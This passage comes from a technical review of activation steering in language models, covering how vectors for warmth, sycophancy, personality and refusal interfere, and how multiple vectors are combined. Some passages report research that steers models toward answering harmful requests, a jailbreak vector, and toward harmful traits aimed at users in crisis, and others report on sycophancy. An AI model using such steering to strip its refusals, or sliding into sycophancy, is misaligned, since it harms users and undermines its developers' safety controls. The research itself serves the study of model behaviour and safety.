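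Edits also stop working as intended beyond a certain size. Ogasawara and colleagues found that the score for power-seeking peaked at a strength of about 0.5 and then fell, and hardly changed below about −0.6. If protecting another trait doubles the length of the edit, the developer may pass the peak before reaching the target.

Correcting an edit for the overlap between vectors may also push activations into regions the model rarely uses. When Ogasawara and colleagues plotted their training examples by warmth and sycophancy, the region for warm, non-sycophantic replies was almost empty, even after they had corrected for the overlap. An edit that raises warmth alone pushes activations toward that region, and the later layers were presumably seldom trained on such activations. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that forcing all the personality directions to be at right angles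 made steering much less effective, and attributes this to the directions being pushed outside the model's natural range. A simpler explanation is that the shared part of the vectors had produced much of the steering effect.

The length of an edit is only a rough measure of its harm, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measure the damage from an edit d as dᵀΣd, where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary activations h. An edit therefore counts as more damaging if it disturbs the directions that the model uses most. On Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, the correlation between this measure and accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks, but stronger steering could raise the measured damage and lower accuracy even if the weighting were wrong. Steering may also do harm by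 producing unusual activations. Avoiding that harm would suggest nearly the opposite weighting, with more weight on directions in which activations vary little.

Whatever weighting M the developer chooses, the cheapest edit is

d = M⁻¹V(VᵀM⁻¹V)⁻¹t

which is the earlier formula when every direction costs the same. Nguyen and colleagues also keep the activation's length fixed, so they have to search for the solution step by step.

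### Right angles do not guarantee independence

The cost formula describes readings taken inside the model, not the model's replies. The steering vector that researchers extract from examples may not be the direction that increases a behavior fastest in the replies.

The angle between two steering vectors doesn't determine whether they control two behaviors separately. Suppose the warmth and sycophancy vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. If an edit d changes sycophancy by (0.6, 0.8) · d, the warmth vector also adds 0.6 points of sycophancy. Now suppose the vectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6. If d changes warmth by (1, −0.75) · d and sycophancy by (0, 1) · d, the first vector adds only warmth and the second adds only sycophancy.

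If each steering vector had length 1 and pointed in the direction that increases its behavior fastest, the warmth vector would affect sycophancy exactly as much as the sycophancy vector affected warmth, and both effects would equal the cosine between the vectors. Ong and colleagues found nothing like this symmetry. Among pairs of behaviors that clearly affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign, depending on the model. In the smaller Gemma model, steering toward thoroughness made replies disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. The cosine cannot predict this difference because it is the same whichever vector is used to steer. The best of several similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

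A more direct test is to force the vectors to be at right angles. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, did this for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They steered each trait up and down and had a judge model score all five from 1 to 5. In Llama 3 8B, with the original vectors, the gap between the two settings averaged 3.1 points for both the intended trait and the most affected other trait. With all the vectors at right angles, the averages were 3.1 and 2.9, so the traits were clearly still not independent. The text also became less fluent, though that comparison relies on scores from the group's previous paper. The steering was strong enough to push the gaps near the maximum of 4 points, which could hide some improvement in separation at lower strengths.

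Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found a similar failure. They took two perpendicular directions that influence whether a model refuses a request, and removed one by subtracting each activation's component along it. Because the directions are perpendicular, this leaves the component along the other direction unchanged at the layer where the subtraction happens. In later layers, though, that component weakened, whichever direction they removed.

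They therefore propose a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one from the activations does not change the activations' cosine similarity with the other at any layer considered. They added a penalty for such changes to their search and found several refusal directions that came close to the standard. Each influenced refusal, though directions found later had weaker effects. Removing several at once had a larger effect than removing one, which suggests that the directions work through partly separate mechanisms.

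All these directions control the same behavior, so the experiment does not show that warmth and sycophancy are separable. The standard also covers removing a direction, not adding one, and applies to activations, not replies. But a developer could try adapting the approach by searching for a direction that raises warmth while penalizing any change in judged sycophancy.

There is also evidence that correlated vectors can be fairly selective. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for being nervous and being careless had a correlation of 0.60, but steering with the nervous vector alone changed carelessness only 18% as much as it changed nervousness. This is one pair, chosen because its vectors overlap, but it shows that a high correlation does not rule out separate control.

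A more basic problem is that cosines depend on how the model stores its activations. Take the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) again, and suppose a model stored each activation (a, b) as (a + b, 3(a − b)). The vectors would become (3, 3) and (3, −3), and their cosine would fall from 0.8 to 0. If the next layer reversed the change, the model would still produce exactly the same text.

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, makes this argument in general form and proposes measuring an edit by how much it changes next-token probabilities. For small edits this change is approximately ½dᵀFd, where F is a matrix computed from the unsteered model. In 99 combinations of model, layer and prompt, the ratio of the actual change to the predicted one had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.95 to 1.22. Using F as the weighting M above, with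 a small correction for directions that barely affect the output, gives the edit that reaches the desired readings with the least change in the output. Change in the output is a better-founded measure of an edit than length, but it does not distinguish between kinds of change in the text, such as making a reply more sycophantic and only rewording it.

### Many vectors can steer the same behavior

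Cosines would be more informative if each behavior had one correct steering vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that it doesn't. A vector is identifiable if no other direction would produce the same outputs. For small edits, adding v changes the model's scores for the possible next tokens by about Jv, where J is the matrix of the scores' sensitivities to the activation. If some direction n has no effect on the scores, then Jn = 0 and

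J(v + n) = Jv

Because n is an inert direction, v, v + n, v + 2n and infinitely many other vectors steer identically. The argument requires only one such direction.

This undermines conclusions drawn from cosines. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), with a cosine of 0.6, and the third entry has no effect on the model. Adding 1 to the third entry of both vectors raises the cosine to 0.8, and adding 1 to one and −1 to the other lowers it to −0.2, but neither change alters how the vectors steer the model.

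It is less clear how much of this freedom real models have. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They added random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to each steering vector and scored the resulting text with classifiers. The scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen, which they consider negligible. This is a demanding test only if the steering vector is not much longer than 1.

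In another test, the perpendicular vector was as long as the original, and the outputs did change. On Qwen, steering for formality moved the next-token scores by a distance of 44, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by another 41. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that this was less than the change from replacing the steering vector with a random one. Adding the perpendicular vector produced 0.67 to 0.73 times as much change as the random replacement on Qwen, and 0.47 to 0.68 times as much on Llama. But replacing a vector with a random one of the same length moves the activation about √2 times as far as adding a perpendicular one, so distance alone would predict a ratio of about 0.71. The Qwen result therefore gives little reason to think the perpendicular directions are inert.

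It seems safe to conclude only that different vectors can have similar effects on one measured trait while differing in their other effects. Consistent with this, Braun found across 36 behaviors that vectors built from seven types of prompt pointed in different directions for the same behavior but steered it about equally well. Among vectors that raise warmth equally well, some may raise sycophancy less than others, and a developer who wants to control both traits can identify those vectors only by measuring sycophancy.

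### Four causes of coupling

When a warmth vector also raises sycophancy, the remedy depends on the cause. The easiest cause to check for is overlap between the targets themselves, either in what they mean or in how the developer measures them. Personality questionnaires provide examples of both. In a sample of 94 people, *ActTraitBench* (2026) found that self-reported extraversion had a correlation of −0.44 with neuroticism and 0.39 with conscientiousness. A model that imitates people accurately should show some of the same correlations. *Beyond Vintage Rotation* (2026) describes a questionnaire item about never wanting to go hang gliding or bungee jumping. The item is meant to measure neuroticism, but answers to it also depend strongly on extraversion.

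To test for overlapping targets, the developer can score a varied set of unsteered replies and check whether the two scores rise and fall together. When Ong and colleagues did this for their 67 behaviors, the strongest pattern explained only 9% to 10% of the variance in unsteered replies, compared with about 64% in the effects of steering. Their judge used the same scoring rules in both cases, so the scoring probably does not account for most of the coupling. The human correlations also do not fully explain the result of Bhandari and colleagues. A correlation of 0.44 suggests a side effect less than half as large as the intended effect, but they found side effects about as large as the intended ones.

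Another possible cause is that the examples used to build the vector mix the traits. If agreement with the user is more common in the warm examples than in the cold ones, the average difference between the two sets includes agreement. Ogasawara and colleagues suspect something like this for warmth and sycophancy, because some examples meant to show one trait seem to show both. They had already held the amount of agreement constant in their warmth examples, so the sycophancy examples may be the bigger problem. Rebuilding each vector from examples balanced on the other trait would test this. If the side effect shrinks, the original examples caused at least part of it.

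Examples can also contain unintended cues. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) studied vectors that change how much risk a model takes. Removing twelve directions for shortcuts such as quantity cues left vectors built from task instructions with only 32% of their effect, while vectors built from the model's own choices kept 74%. The instruction-based vectors apparently represent quantities more than risk.

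The developer could also build a single vector for the combined goal by contrasting warm replies that correct the user with cold replies that agree. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built joint vectors like this for twelve pairs of personality traits, contrasting fictional characters who scored high on both traits with characters who scored low on both. Combinations of the two single-trait vectors only partly reproduced these joint vectors, so a joint vector may offer something that the separate ones lack. But each joint vector came from only ten high-scoring and ten low-scoring characters, and some of the part that wasn't reproduced could be noise.

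Better examples will not help separate warmth from sycophancy if the model uses one internal representation for both. Yap's agent vectors may have had a similar problem, since they all mainly changed whether the agent acted or asked the user. To test for a shared representation, the developer can remove the warmth vector's components along known sycophancy directions, then measure how much of its effect on warmth remains. If most of the effect disappears, the vector was changing warmth mainly through directions that also control sycophancy.

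*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* applied this kind of test to two sets of directions, one for the risks a model takes and one for the attitude to risk it reports. Removing the self-report directions left the behavior vectors with 97% or 92% of their effect, depending on how the vectors were built. The two sets barely overlapped to begin with, so this mainly confirms that the small overlap was unimportant. The paper also notes that removing directions one group at a time can miss a dependence on several groups together.

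Finally, the two directions may be separate where the developer edits the model but combined by later layers. To check, the developer can add the warmth vector and track the sycophancy reading from the edited layer onward. If the reading jumps at the edited layer, the directions overlap there, but if the change starts at zero and grows, later layers are responsible, as in the refusal experiment of Wollschläger and colleagues.

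Ong and colleagues provide some evidence that this is common. They tried to predict the side effects of new vectors using only unsteered text. Simply comparing each vector with directions that detect the other behaviors gave predictions whose rank correlations with the measured effects were 0.25 to 0.34. Adding an estimate of how the next four or five layers transform the vector raised the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.39. If later layers are the cause, steering at a later layer may help. That also leaves fewer layers to produce the intended change, so the developer should compare the ratio of sycophancy to warmth, not just check whether sycophancy fell.

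## What steering one behavior does to others

Most steering experiments measure only the target behavior and perhaps the quality of the text. A few steer one behavior and measure many others, which fills in at least one column of the effect matrix. In these experiments, side effects range from barely detectable to larger than the intended change, and they depend heavily on the model and the steering method.

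### Five steering methods and seventeen tests

In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) compared five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They steered each model toward one goal at a time: answering harmful requests, hallucinating less, or showing less social bias. They then ran the steered model on 17 tests, including tests of sycophancy, morality, political views and reasoning, and compared its scores with the unsteered model's.

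Three of the methods, contrastive activation addition (CAA), PCA and LAT, add a vector. PCA takes its vector from the main direction in which activations vary, and LAT from the main direction in which randomly paired activations differ. The other two methods, DIM and ACE, compute a difference of means and remove the activations' component along it. ACE then adds back a fixed average amount. Neither DIM nor ACE had an adjustable strength in this experiment, so each was an on-off instrument, like a prompt instruction.

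Scores for social behaviors fell most, by as much as 76%, the largest drop among hundreds of measurements. This group covers sycophancy, favoring a brand, claiming human-like traits and needlessly prolonging a conversation. A judge model read replies to about 110 prompts for each behavior, and the score is the percentage of replies free of it. The paper lists changes as differences from the unsteered score, so the 76% is presumably in percentage points. A drop that large would take a model from, say, 90 clean replies in 100 to 14.

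Typical side effects were much smaller. Siu and colleagues summarize them as entanglement:

E = √( (1/n) Σ (y′ᵢ − yᵢ)² )

Here yᵢ and y′ᵢ are the scores on off-target test i before and after steering, and n is the number of off-target tests. Averaged over the methods, entanglement in the most affected area exceeded 10% on Llama and was around 5% on the other two models. It stayed below 2% in reasoning. Squaring removes the sign, so a fall in sycophancy counts the same as a rise. Random variation also raises the figure.

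The reasoning test could easily miss damage to longer chains of reasoning, because the models had to answer each question with a single token. Raj's steered models lost about 10 points on math problems, which usually take several steps.

To compare methods, Siu and colleagues divide effectiveness, the improvement on the target, by entanglement. The best and worst ratios on the three main models were:

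| Goal | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | ACE on Qwen, 9.40 | LAT on Gemma, −0.73 |
| Less hallucination | PCA on Llama, 1.71 | ACE on Gemma, −0.96 |
| Less bias | LAT on Qwen, 8.70 | CAA on Gemma, −0.41 |

Entanglement cannot be negative, so a negative ratio means that steering made the target behavior worse. A high ratio can come from weak steering that has little effect on any behavior. This seems to be the case for LAT and bias, since even the successful attempts to reduce bias had an effectiveness below 20%.

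For all these figures, Siu and colleagues discarded any vector that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a set amount. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled, so the size of the side effects depends partly on how cautiously the operator chooses the vector.

Steering vectors extracted with PCA and CAA both made Llama invent fewer facts, but the PCA vector made it contradict supplied documents less often, while the CAA vector made it contradict them more often. With these signs, the two vectors' columns in the effect matrix can't be multiples of each other, so a developer with both vectors has two independent instruments for the two kinds of hallucination, provided their effects add when the vectors are used together. Trying a second extraction method for the same behavior may therefore be an easy way to gain another instrument.

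The side effects did not carry over between models, so an effect matrix measured on one model is a poor guide to another. Steering against contradictions moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Teaching the models to answer harmful requests sharply worsened explicit bias and moral judgment in Llama but hardly changed them in Qwen.

### An effect matrix for personality

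Bhandari and colleagues steered the Big Five personality traits and published the effect of every vector on every trait. The table below shows the results for Llama 3 8B with the vectors forced to be at right angles to each other. Traits are scored from 1 to 5, and each entry is the trait's score with the vector added minus its score with the vector subtracted.

| Change in | Openness vector | Conscientiousness vector | Extraversion vector | Agreeableness vector | Neuroticism vector |
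|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.90 | 1.44 | 1.88 | 2.89 | −1.38 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.90 | 2.89 | −0.38 | 2.78 | −2.50 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | −1.11 | 3.00 | 2.44 | −1.63 |
| Agreeableness | 2.70 | 2.56 | 1.25 | 3.67 | −3.13 |
| Neuroticism | −3.00 | −2.00 | −2.50 | −3.11 | 3.25 |

Most of these vectors have roughly the same effect, making the model more open, conscientious, extraverted and agreeable and less neurotic. The neuroticism vector does the reverse. Bhandari and colleagues describe this as movement along a broad social axis. Conscientiousness and extraversion are exceptions, since steering toward one hardly increases the other and sometimes reduces it.

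Some pairs of traits are therefore much easier to separate than others. One swing is the full change from subtracting a vector to adding it, and the figures here assume that effects are proportional to the size of the swing and add up across vectors. Raising conscientiousness by 1 point while holding extraversion fixed takes 0.36 of a swing of the conscientiousness vector and 0.13 of a swing of the extraversion vector. Raising agreeableness by 1 point while holding openness fixed takes 1.02 swings of the agreeableness vector and −1.02 of the openness vector. Bhandari and colleagues tested only half a swing in each direction from the unsteered model, so the agreeableness change needs about twice the range they tested.

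Ministral 8B showed a similar pattern. With the original vectors, steering neuroticism changed neuroticism by only 0.7 points and extraversion by −1.2, while steering agreeableness changed neuroticism by −3.3. A developer who wanted to lower Ministral's neuroticism would do better with the agreeableness vector than with the neuroticism vector.

*PERSONA* steered several traits at once and reached a more optimistic conclusion, that its trait vectors are causally independent. Its traits are narrower (nervous, careless, dependable), which may explain part of the disagreement. It also reports that some traits, such as dependability, were close to their maximum before steering. Side effects could not raise those scores much further, which can make the vectors look more independent than they are.

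*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) also suggests that the Big Five may be too broad. Each trait averages over many questionnaire items, and so does its vector. In that study, the vectors detected personality well but steered it unreliably, and explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode them. An effect matrix measured under a neutral prompt may therefore not apply when the system prompt describes a persona.

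### What noise does to the rank

The table for Llama has rank 5, but this is weak evidence that the five vectors are independent instruments, because random error almost always gives a measured matrix full rank. Even if all five vectors had the same pattern of effects and differed only in scale, small errors in the entries would make them look like five instruments.

The singular values calculated from the table are about 11.8, 4.0, 1.1, 0.8 and 0.2 for Llama. For Ministral with perpendicular vectors, they are about 10.1, 1.9, 1.5 and two values below 0.8. The largest singular value accounts for 88% of the sum of squares on Llama and 94% on Ministral, and the participation ratios are only 1.3 and 1.1.

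Some of these singular values may be nonzero only because of measurement error. The errors form a matrix of their own, and they can shift each singular value by at most the largest singular value of that matrix. A measured singular value below that limit could truly be zero.

We can roughly estimate the error on repeated runs because Bhandari and colleagues made perpendicular vectors by two procedures that seem to have produced almost the same result. Matching entries in the two resulting tables typically differ by about 0.14 points, which implies an error of about 0.1 per entry. A five-by-five table of such errors would have a largest singular value of about 0.4, so four of Llama's five effects would be above the noise.

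A developer, however, wants to know what the vectors do outside that questionnaire. The entries are multiples of one-eighth, one-ninth or one-tenth, so each probably averages only 8 to 10 answers. If a vector's effect varies by about one point from question to question, the error per entry is about 0.33 and the noise level rises to about 1.2. Llama would then have two clear effects, the social axis and a weaker one that moves conscientiousness and extraversion in opposite directions. Ministral would have one clear effect and two borderline ones.

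The same error makes it uncertain whether the openness and agreeableness vectors have independent effects on those two traits. They do only if the determinant, 2.90 × 3.67 − 2.89 × 2.70, differs from zero. It is about 2.8, with an error of roughly 2.0. Asking a hundred questions per trait instead of ten would cut that error by about two-thirds.

More questions would not remove a halo effect in the judge's scores, which would make the strongest pattern look stronger than it is.

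The number of dimensions found depends on which vectors and behaviors the researchers include, so these results don't mean that a model's personality has two dimensions. Researchers who test five traits can find at most five dimensions. Ong and colleagues found participation ratios just under 5 for their 67 behaviors, and even those might rise with a different list.

Some papers also use "rank" for something else. In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, Chia, Wong and Pan (2026) set out to make models harmful to users in crisis so that they could test protections. They built vectors for eight harmful traits using a method from *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025). Each vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on replies to prompts that encourage the trait and on replies to prompts that discourage it, averaged over all the words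 of each reply.

At strength 2, even single vectors made the text incoherent, so Chia and colleagues kept only the part of each vector that lay within the main directions of the model's normal activations. They tried keeping 4 to 256 directions and used 32 to 256 in the final models. These numbers describe how activations vary, not how the vectors affect behavior. Eight vectors have at most eight independent effects, even in a 256-dimensional subspace. Chia and colleagues also wanted to raise all the harmful traits together, so success did not require independent vectors.

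### Vectors built for two traits at once

A developer who wants a brainstorming assistant to be both imaginative and logical could add two vectors or build one vector for the combination. Zai and colleagues compared these options inside the model, using eight "functions" from Carl Jung's theory of personality, such as introverted thinking (checking ideas for internal logic) and extraverted intuition (exploring possibilities). The theory is controversial in psychology, and they treated the functions only as scores on a questionnaire.

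They had models play more than 2,100 fictional characters and fill in the questionnaire as each one, then built joint vectors for twelve pairs of functions, each combining an introverted function with an extraverted one. For each joint vector u₁₂, they looked for the mix of the two single-function vectors that came closest to it:

u₁₂ ≈ w₁u₁ + w₂u₂

When the joint vector was scaled to length 1, the part that no mix of single-function vectors could reproduce had an average length of 0.38 on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.35 on Qwen3 8B and 0.19 on Gemma 3 4B. Zai and colleagues consider this part substantial on Llama and Qwen. However, the single-function vectors explain about 84%, 87% and 93% of the joint vectors' squared length, respectively.

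These percentages need a baseline, because the vectors for different functions overlap. Vectors for two unrelated functions explained about 38% on Llama and Qwen, so the matching functions contribute a lot there. On Gemma, the unrelated functions explained about 82%, so 93% is much less impressive. The worst fit on all three models was introverted sensing with extraverted intuition, where the unexplained part had a length of 0.60 to 0.68.

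A fitted mix of the two single vectors leaves part of the joint vector unexplained. If that part changes behavior, the joint vector is a third independent instrument. Otherwise, it has the same effect as the mix. Zai and colleagues steered Llama with the joint vector for introverted thinking and extraverted intuition, and both scores moved. They did not steer with the fitted mixes, so their experiment can't show whether the unexplained part changes behavior.

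The single-function results also show that a reachable set can lie mostly below the unsteered score, in this case because the models already scored high. On a 100-point scale, the best vector moved its function's score across a range of 52.6 points, but no vector on any model raised a score more than 10.8 points above its unsteered value. The scores are the model's own questionnaire answers, so it is uncertain whether a reader would notice the changes.

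### Warmth and sycophancy when the instrument is training

Warmth and sycophancy also move together when the developer retrains the model. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 real conversations with chatbots and had the replies rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained Llama 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia.

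The gap in error rate between warm and original models grew when the user seemed vulnerable, from 7.4 points with no personal context to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. Only about 4 of those points count as extra sycophancy, because the warm models also made more mistakes when the user hadn't suggested a wrong answer.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks on whether warmth was the cause. General knowledge and math scores stayed about the same, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The models refused harmful requests about as often as before. They also retrained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals to 13 points below. In an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and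 empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) used system prompts instead of training to make models warmer. Error rates rose by up to 14 points on Qwen 32B and 12 on Llama 70B when the user held a wrong belief.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that training on casual chat damages a model's accuracy whatever the tone. For comparison, they also trained on the original replies with no change of style, which the earlier study had not done. They used 15,870 conversations and three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model.

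Neutral training did as much damage as warm training. The DeepSeek model lost 27 points on math problems after neutral training and 23 after warm training. Three of the tests, on misconceptions, trivia and medicine, match ones that Ibrahim and colleagues used. The warm and neutral versions differed on average by less than half a point on those three tests.

This weakens the case that warmth causes mistakes, at least in small models, but it does not explain why cold training did no harm. Ibrahim and colleagues used a tenth as many conversations and ran the cold test only on larger models, and either difference could matter. The quality of the replies could also matter, because the neutral replies were the originals, while the warm and cold ones were rewritten, which may have corrected some mistakes.

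The test that Shi and colleagues used could hardly have detected an increase in sycophancy, because their models chose the sycophantic answer about 94% to 96% of the time before any training. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether warmth makes a model more sycophantic.

Their second experiment comes closer to separating the two. They built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, and made two versions of it. In one, every reply was warm. In the other, replies were direct for math, firm where the user invited flattery, and warm for emotional support. On Llama, the mixed-tone version raised the share of non-sycophantic answers from 3.7% to 9.6%, while the all-warm version left it unchanged. Shi and colleagues report that the mixed-tone version also improved empathy.

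The counting rule offers a simple explanation. About 15% of the examples in the mixed version taught the model to be firm with users who invited flattery. This amounts to a second instrument, aimed at sycophancy, alongside the examples that taught warmth. The uniformly warm versions still scored 7 to 29 points lower than the mixed ones on a test of whether models stick to what they believe under pressure.

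Training for warmth may also affect refusals. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that this training made models easier to trick into harmful answers, though Ibrahim and colleagues found no such change. Cheung and Yang rewrote the training conversations so that the user was disagreeable and the assistant stayed warm, and they report that this helped across four models. Like the mixed-tone result, this suggests that much of the coupling comes from what usually appears alongside warmth in the training data.

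Part of the effect may also come from the scoring. *FIGS* (2026) tested its judge on 50 pairs of replies with the same warm opening and reasoning, where one reply ended with a justified conclusion and the other with uncritical agreement. The judge distinguished the two in 48 pairs. An older sycophancy scorer flagged some warm replies that this judge cleared, so it would have counted some warmth as sycophancy.

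### Model sizes

Nearly all the steering results come from small models. Siu and colleagues tested models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, Bhandari and colleagues about 8 billion, Zai and colleagues 4 to 8 billion, and Chia and colleagues up to 14 billion. The largest model in the steering experiments described so far is Yap's agent, with 35 billion. The training experiments include larger models, up to Llama 70B and GPT-4o, and Ibrahim and colleagues found the loss of accuracy at every size they tested.

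Siu and colleagues also ran their tests on three sizes of Qwen2.5 to see whether results from small models carry over to larger ones. LAT had the best ratio for reducing bias at every size. DIM's ratio rose from −2.67 at 1.5 billion parameters, where the method made bias worse, to 0.53 at 3 billion and 6.76 at 7 billion, where it ranked second. A developer working with a much larger model could reasonably use these studies to decide which side effects to look for, but would have to measure again how large they are.

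## Methods for combining steering vectors

A developer who has a warmth vector and a sycophancy vector must decide how to combine them. The simplest way is to add both to the same activation. Newer methods add them at different layers, set readings to chosen values, rotate the activation, or train a small network to choose the edit. By the counting rule, another instrument with independent effects would help most, but many of these methods instead make the existing instruments act differently from one token to the next, or only rescale them.

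### Plain addition and its two faults

With k vectors, addition gives

h′ = h + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ

and each strength a is an instrument if the operator can set it separately.

One problem with adding steering vectors is that they differ in length, so at equal strengths the longest dominates the sum. Ghasemi and colleagues measured vectors for several personality traits at three layers of Llama 3.2 3B. In layer 7, the longest vector was 2.8 times the length of the shortest, while in layers 14 and 21 the ratio was only 1.4 and 1.6. The trait with the longest vector also varied by layer. A common fix is to equalize lengths across the whole set of behaviors. Ogasawara and colleagues object that including one trait in the set then changes how strongly the vectors for the others steer.

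The other fault is that steering vectors can overlap. If the warmth and sycophancy directions have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8, adding one unit of each raises both readings by 1.8 instead of the intended 1. Adding one unit of warmth and subtracting one of sycophancy changes the readings by only +0.2 and −0.2, because the two edits mostly cancel.

Both targets can still be hit despite these two faults. In this example, strengths of 5 and −5 change the readings by exactly 1 and −1, though the resulting edit is 3.2 units long. The mistake is choosing each strength without accounting for the other vector.

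Experiments that add steering vectors together have rarely searched for the right strength for each vector. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, describe an early test by van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), who summed the vectors for several safety-related concepts and added the result in one place. The test was largely unsuccessful because the behaviors interfered with one another. But a sum in fixed proportions has only one adjustable strength, so it counts as one instrument however many vectors it contains. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, likewise averaged the vectors and searched for one overall strength per combination. Ghasemi and colleagues used the same kind of search. The failures reported in these papers seem to be failures of addition in fixed proportions.

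Adding more vectors also weakens each one if the total edit has a maximum safe size. If the vectors are perpendicular and equal in length, each can be at most 71% as long as a single vector could be when there are two, and 58% when there are three.

### A separate layer for each vector

*Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* reports more success at applying several instructions at once. According to Kang and colleagues, this was a side experiment on one model, and each vector was added at a different layer. They suspected that adding vectors had failed elsewhere because the layers and strengths were badly chosen, and they tested this on four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

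Kang and colleagues built vectors for the language of the reply, for conciseness, and for answering harmful requests (a jailbreak), and scaled each to length 1. They tried each vector alone at four layers and five strengths. Language steering worked best at the earliest layer (layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B), and the other two vectors worked best, or nearly so, at the second (layer 14). They then combined the vectors without changing these settings.

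One classifier checked the language, another checked whether the reply was unsafe, and a judge model rated relevance. The conciseness score was the fraction by which steering shortened the reply. The combined score was the harmonic mean, which falls below the ordinary average when scores are uneven. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25.

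Combining language and jailbreak steering beat written instructions on all four models, and combining both with conciseness steering also beat instructions. Combining only language and conciseness generally did worse than instructions, and the results varied more between languages. Adding the jailbreak vector probably didn't fix whatever went wrong with the other two. More likely, instructions did poorly whenever jailbreaking was involved because the prompted models often refused, and refusals lower the harmonic mean. Language with conciseness, where adding vectors generally did worse, is therefore the fairest of the three tests, since a model can easily follow both instructions.

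One reply that Kang and colleagues list as a success shows the difficulty. When a user asked how vaccinations work and what herd immunity is, Llama 3.1 8B answered in one short line of ungrammatical German that left out herd immunity.

Part of the variation between languages may come from the conciseness score, which counts tokens, because some languages need more tokens than English for the same content. A steered reply with half the content of the English original but 1.5 times as many tokens per idea would score 0.25 instead of 0.5. This also lowers the scores for written instructions, so it does not explain why they did better.

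The experiment also doesn't show that addition works because the vectors are applied at separate layers. Kang and colleagues report no comparison with all vectors at one layer, and in every model the jailbreak and conciseness vectors shared a layer. The vectors were also nearly perpendicular, which might have been enough to make addition work. Kang and colleagues suggest that low cosines between vectors may be a prerequisite for combining them. As preliminary support, they point to Qwen2.5 32B, where adding the jailbreak vector reduced success, compared with language steering alone, only for German and Russian, the two languages with the highest cosines with the jailbreak vector in late layers.

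However, the combined runs added no vectors at those late layers. When a run adds one vector at layer 6 and another at layer 14, the overlap that matters is between the second vector and the first after layers 7 to 14 have transformed it. The cosine between two vectors extracted at the same layer doesn't measure this overlap.

Moving a vector to another layer leaves the number of instruments unchanged but can change that vector's column in the effect matrix. If two vectors have nearly proportional effects at one layer, moving one of them might make their effects less proportional. A developer could also use the same vector at two layers with separate strengths, which would count as two instruments if the effects differed enough.

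### Setting a trait instead of pushing it

Ogasawara and colleagues changed three things about plain addition, and it is worth keeping them apart because they do not contribute equally.

They first looked for the range of strengths over which each vector steadily raises its trait, and relabeled the ends of that range −1 and +1. If a vector works from −0.8 to 1.3, a strength of 1 now means adding 1.3 times the vector. This is pure rescaling, but it prevents some damage. On Llama 3.1 8B, they steered against social bias, against toxicity and toward truthfulness, all at once:

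| Method | Unbiased answers (%) | Non-toxic answers (%) | Truthful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.5 | 89.0 | 63.0 |
| Addition, original strengths | 48.0 | 47.0 | 43.5 |
| Addition, rescaled | 59.0 | 81.0 | 54.0 |
| Setting one trait after another | 72.0 | 96.0 | 84.0 |
| Setting all traits together | 69.5 | 95.0 | 78.5 |

Rescaled addition was still no better than leaving the model alone. The large gains came with the second change, which Ogasawara and colleagues call parameterized steering. Instead of adding the same amount to every activation, it moves each activation to a chosen reading:

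h′ = h + (t − u · h)u

Here u is the trait's direction, scaled to length 1, and t is the desired reading. Suppose two tokens have warmth readings of 1 and 3. Adding 2 units to each gives 3 and 5, while setting both readings to 4 adds 3 units to the first token and 1 to the second. In the basic version, a strength of +1 sets t to the average reading of examples that show the trait, and −1 sets it to the average for the opposite examples.

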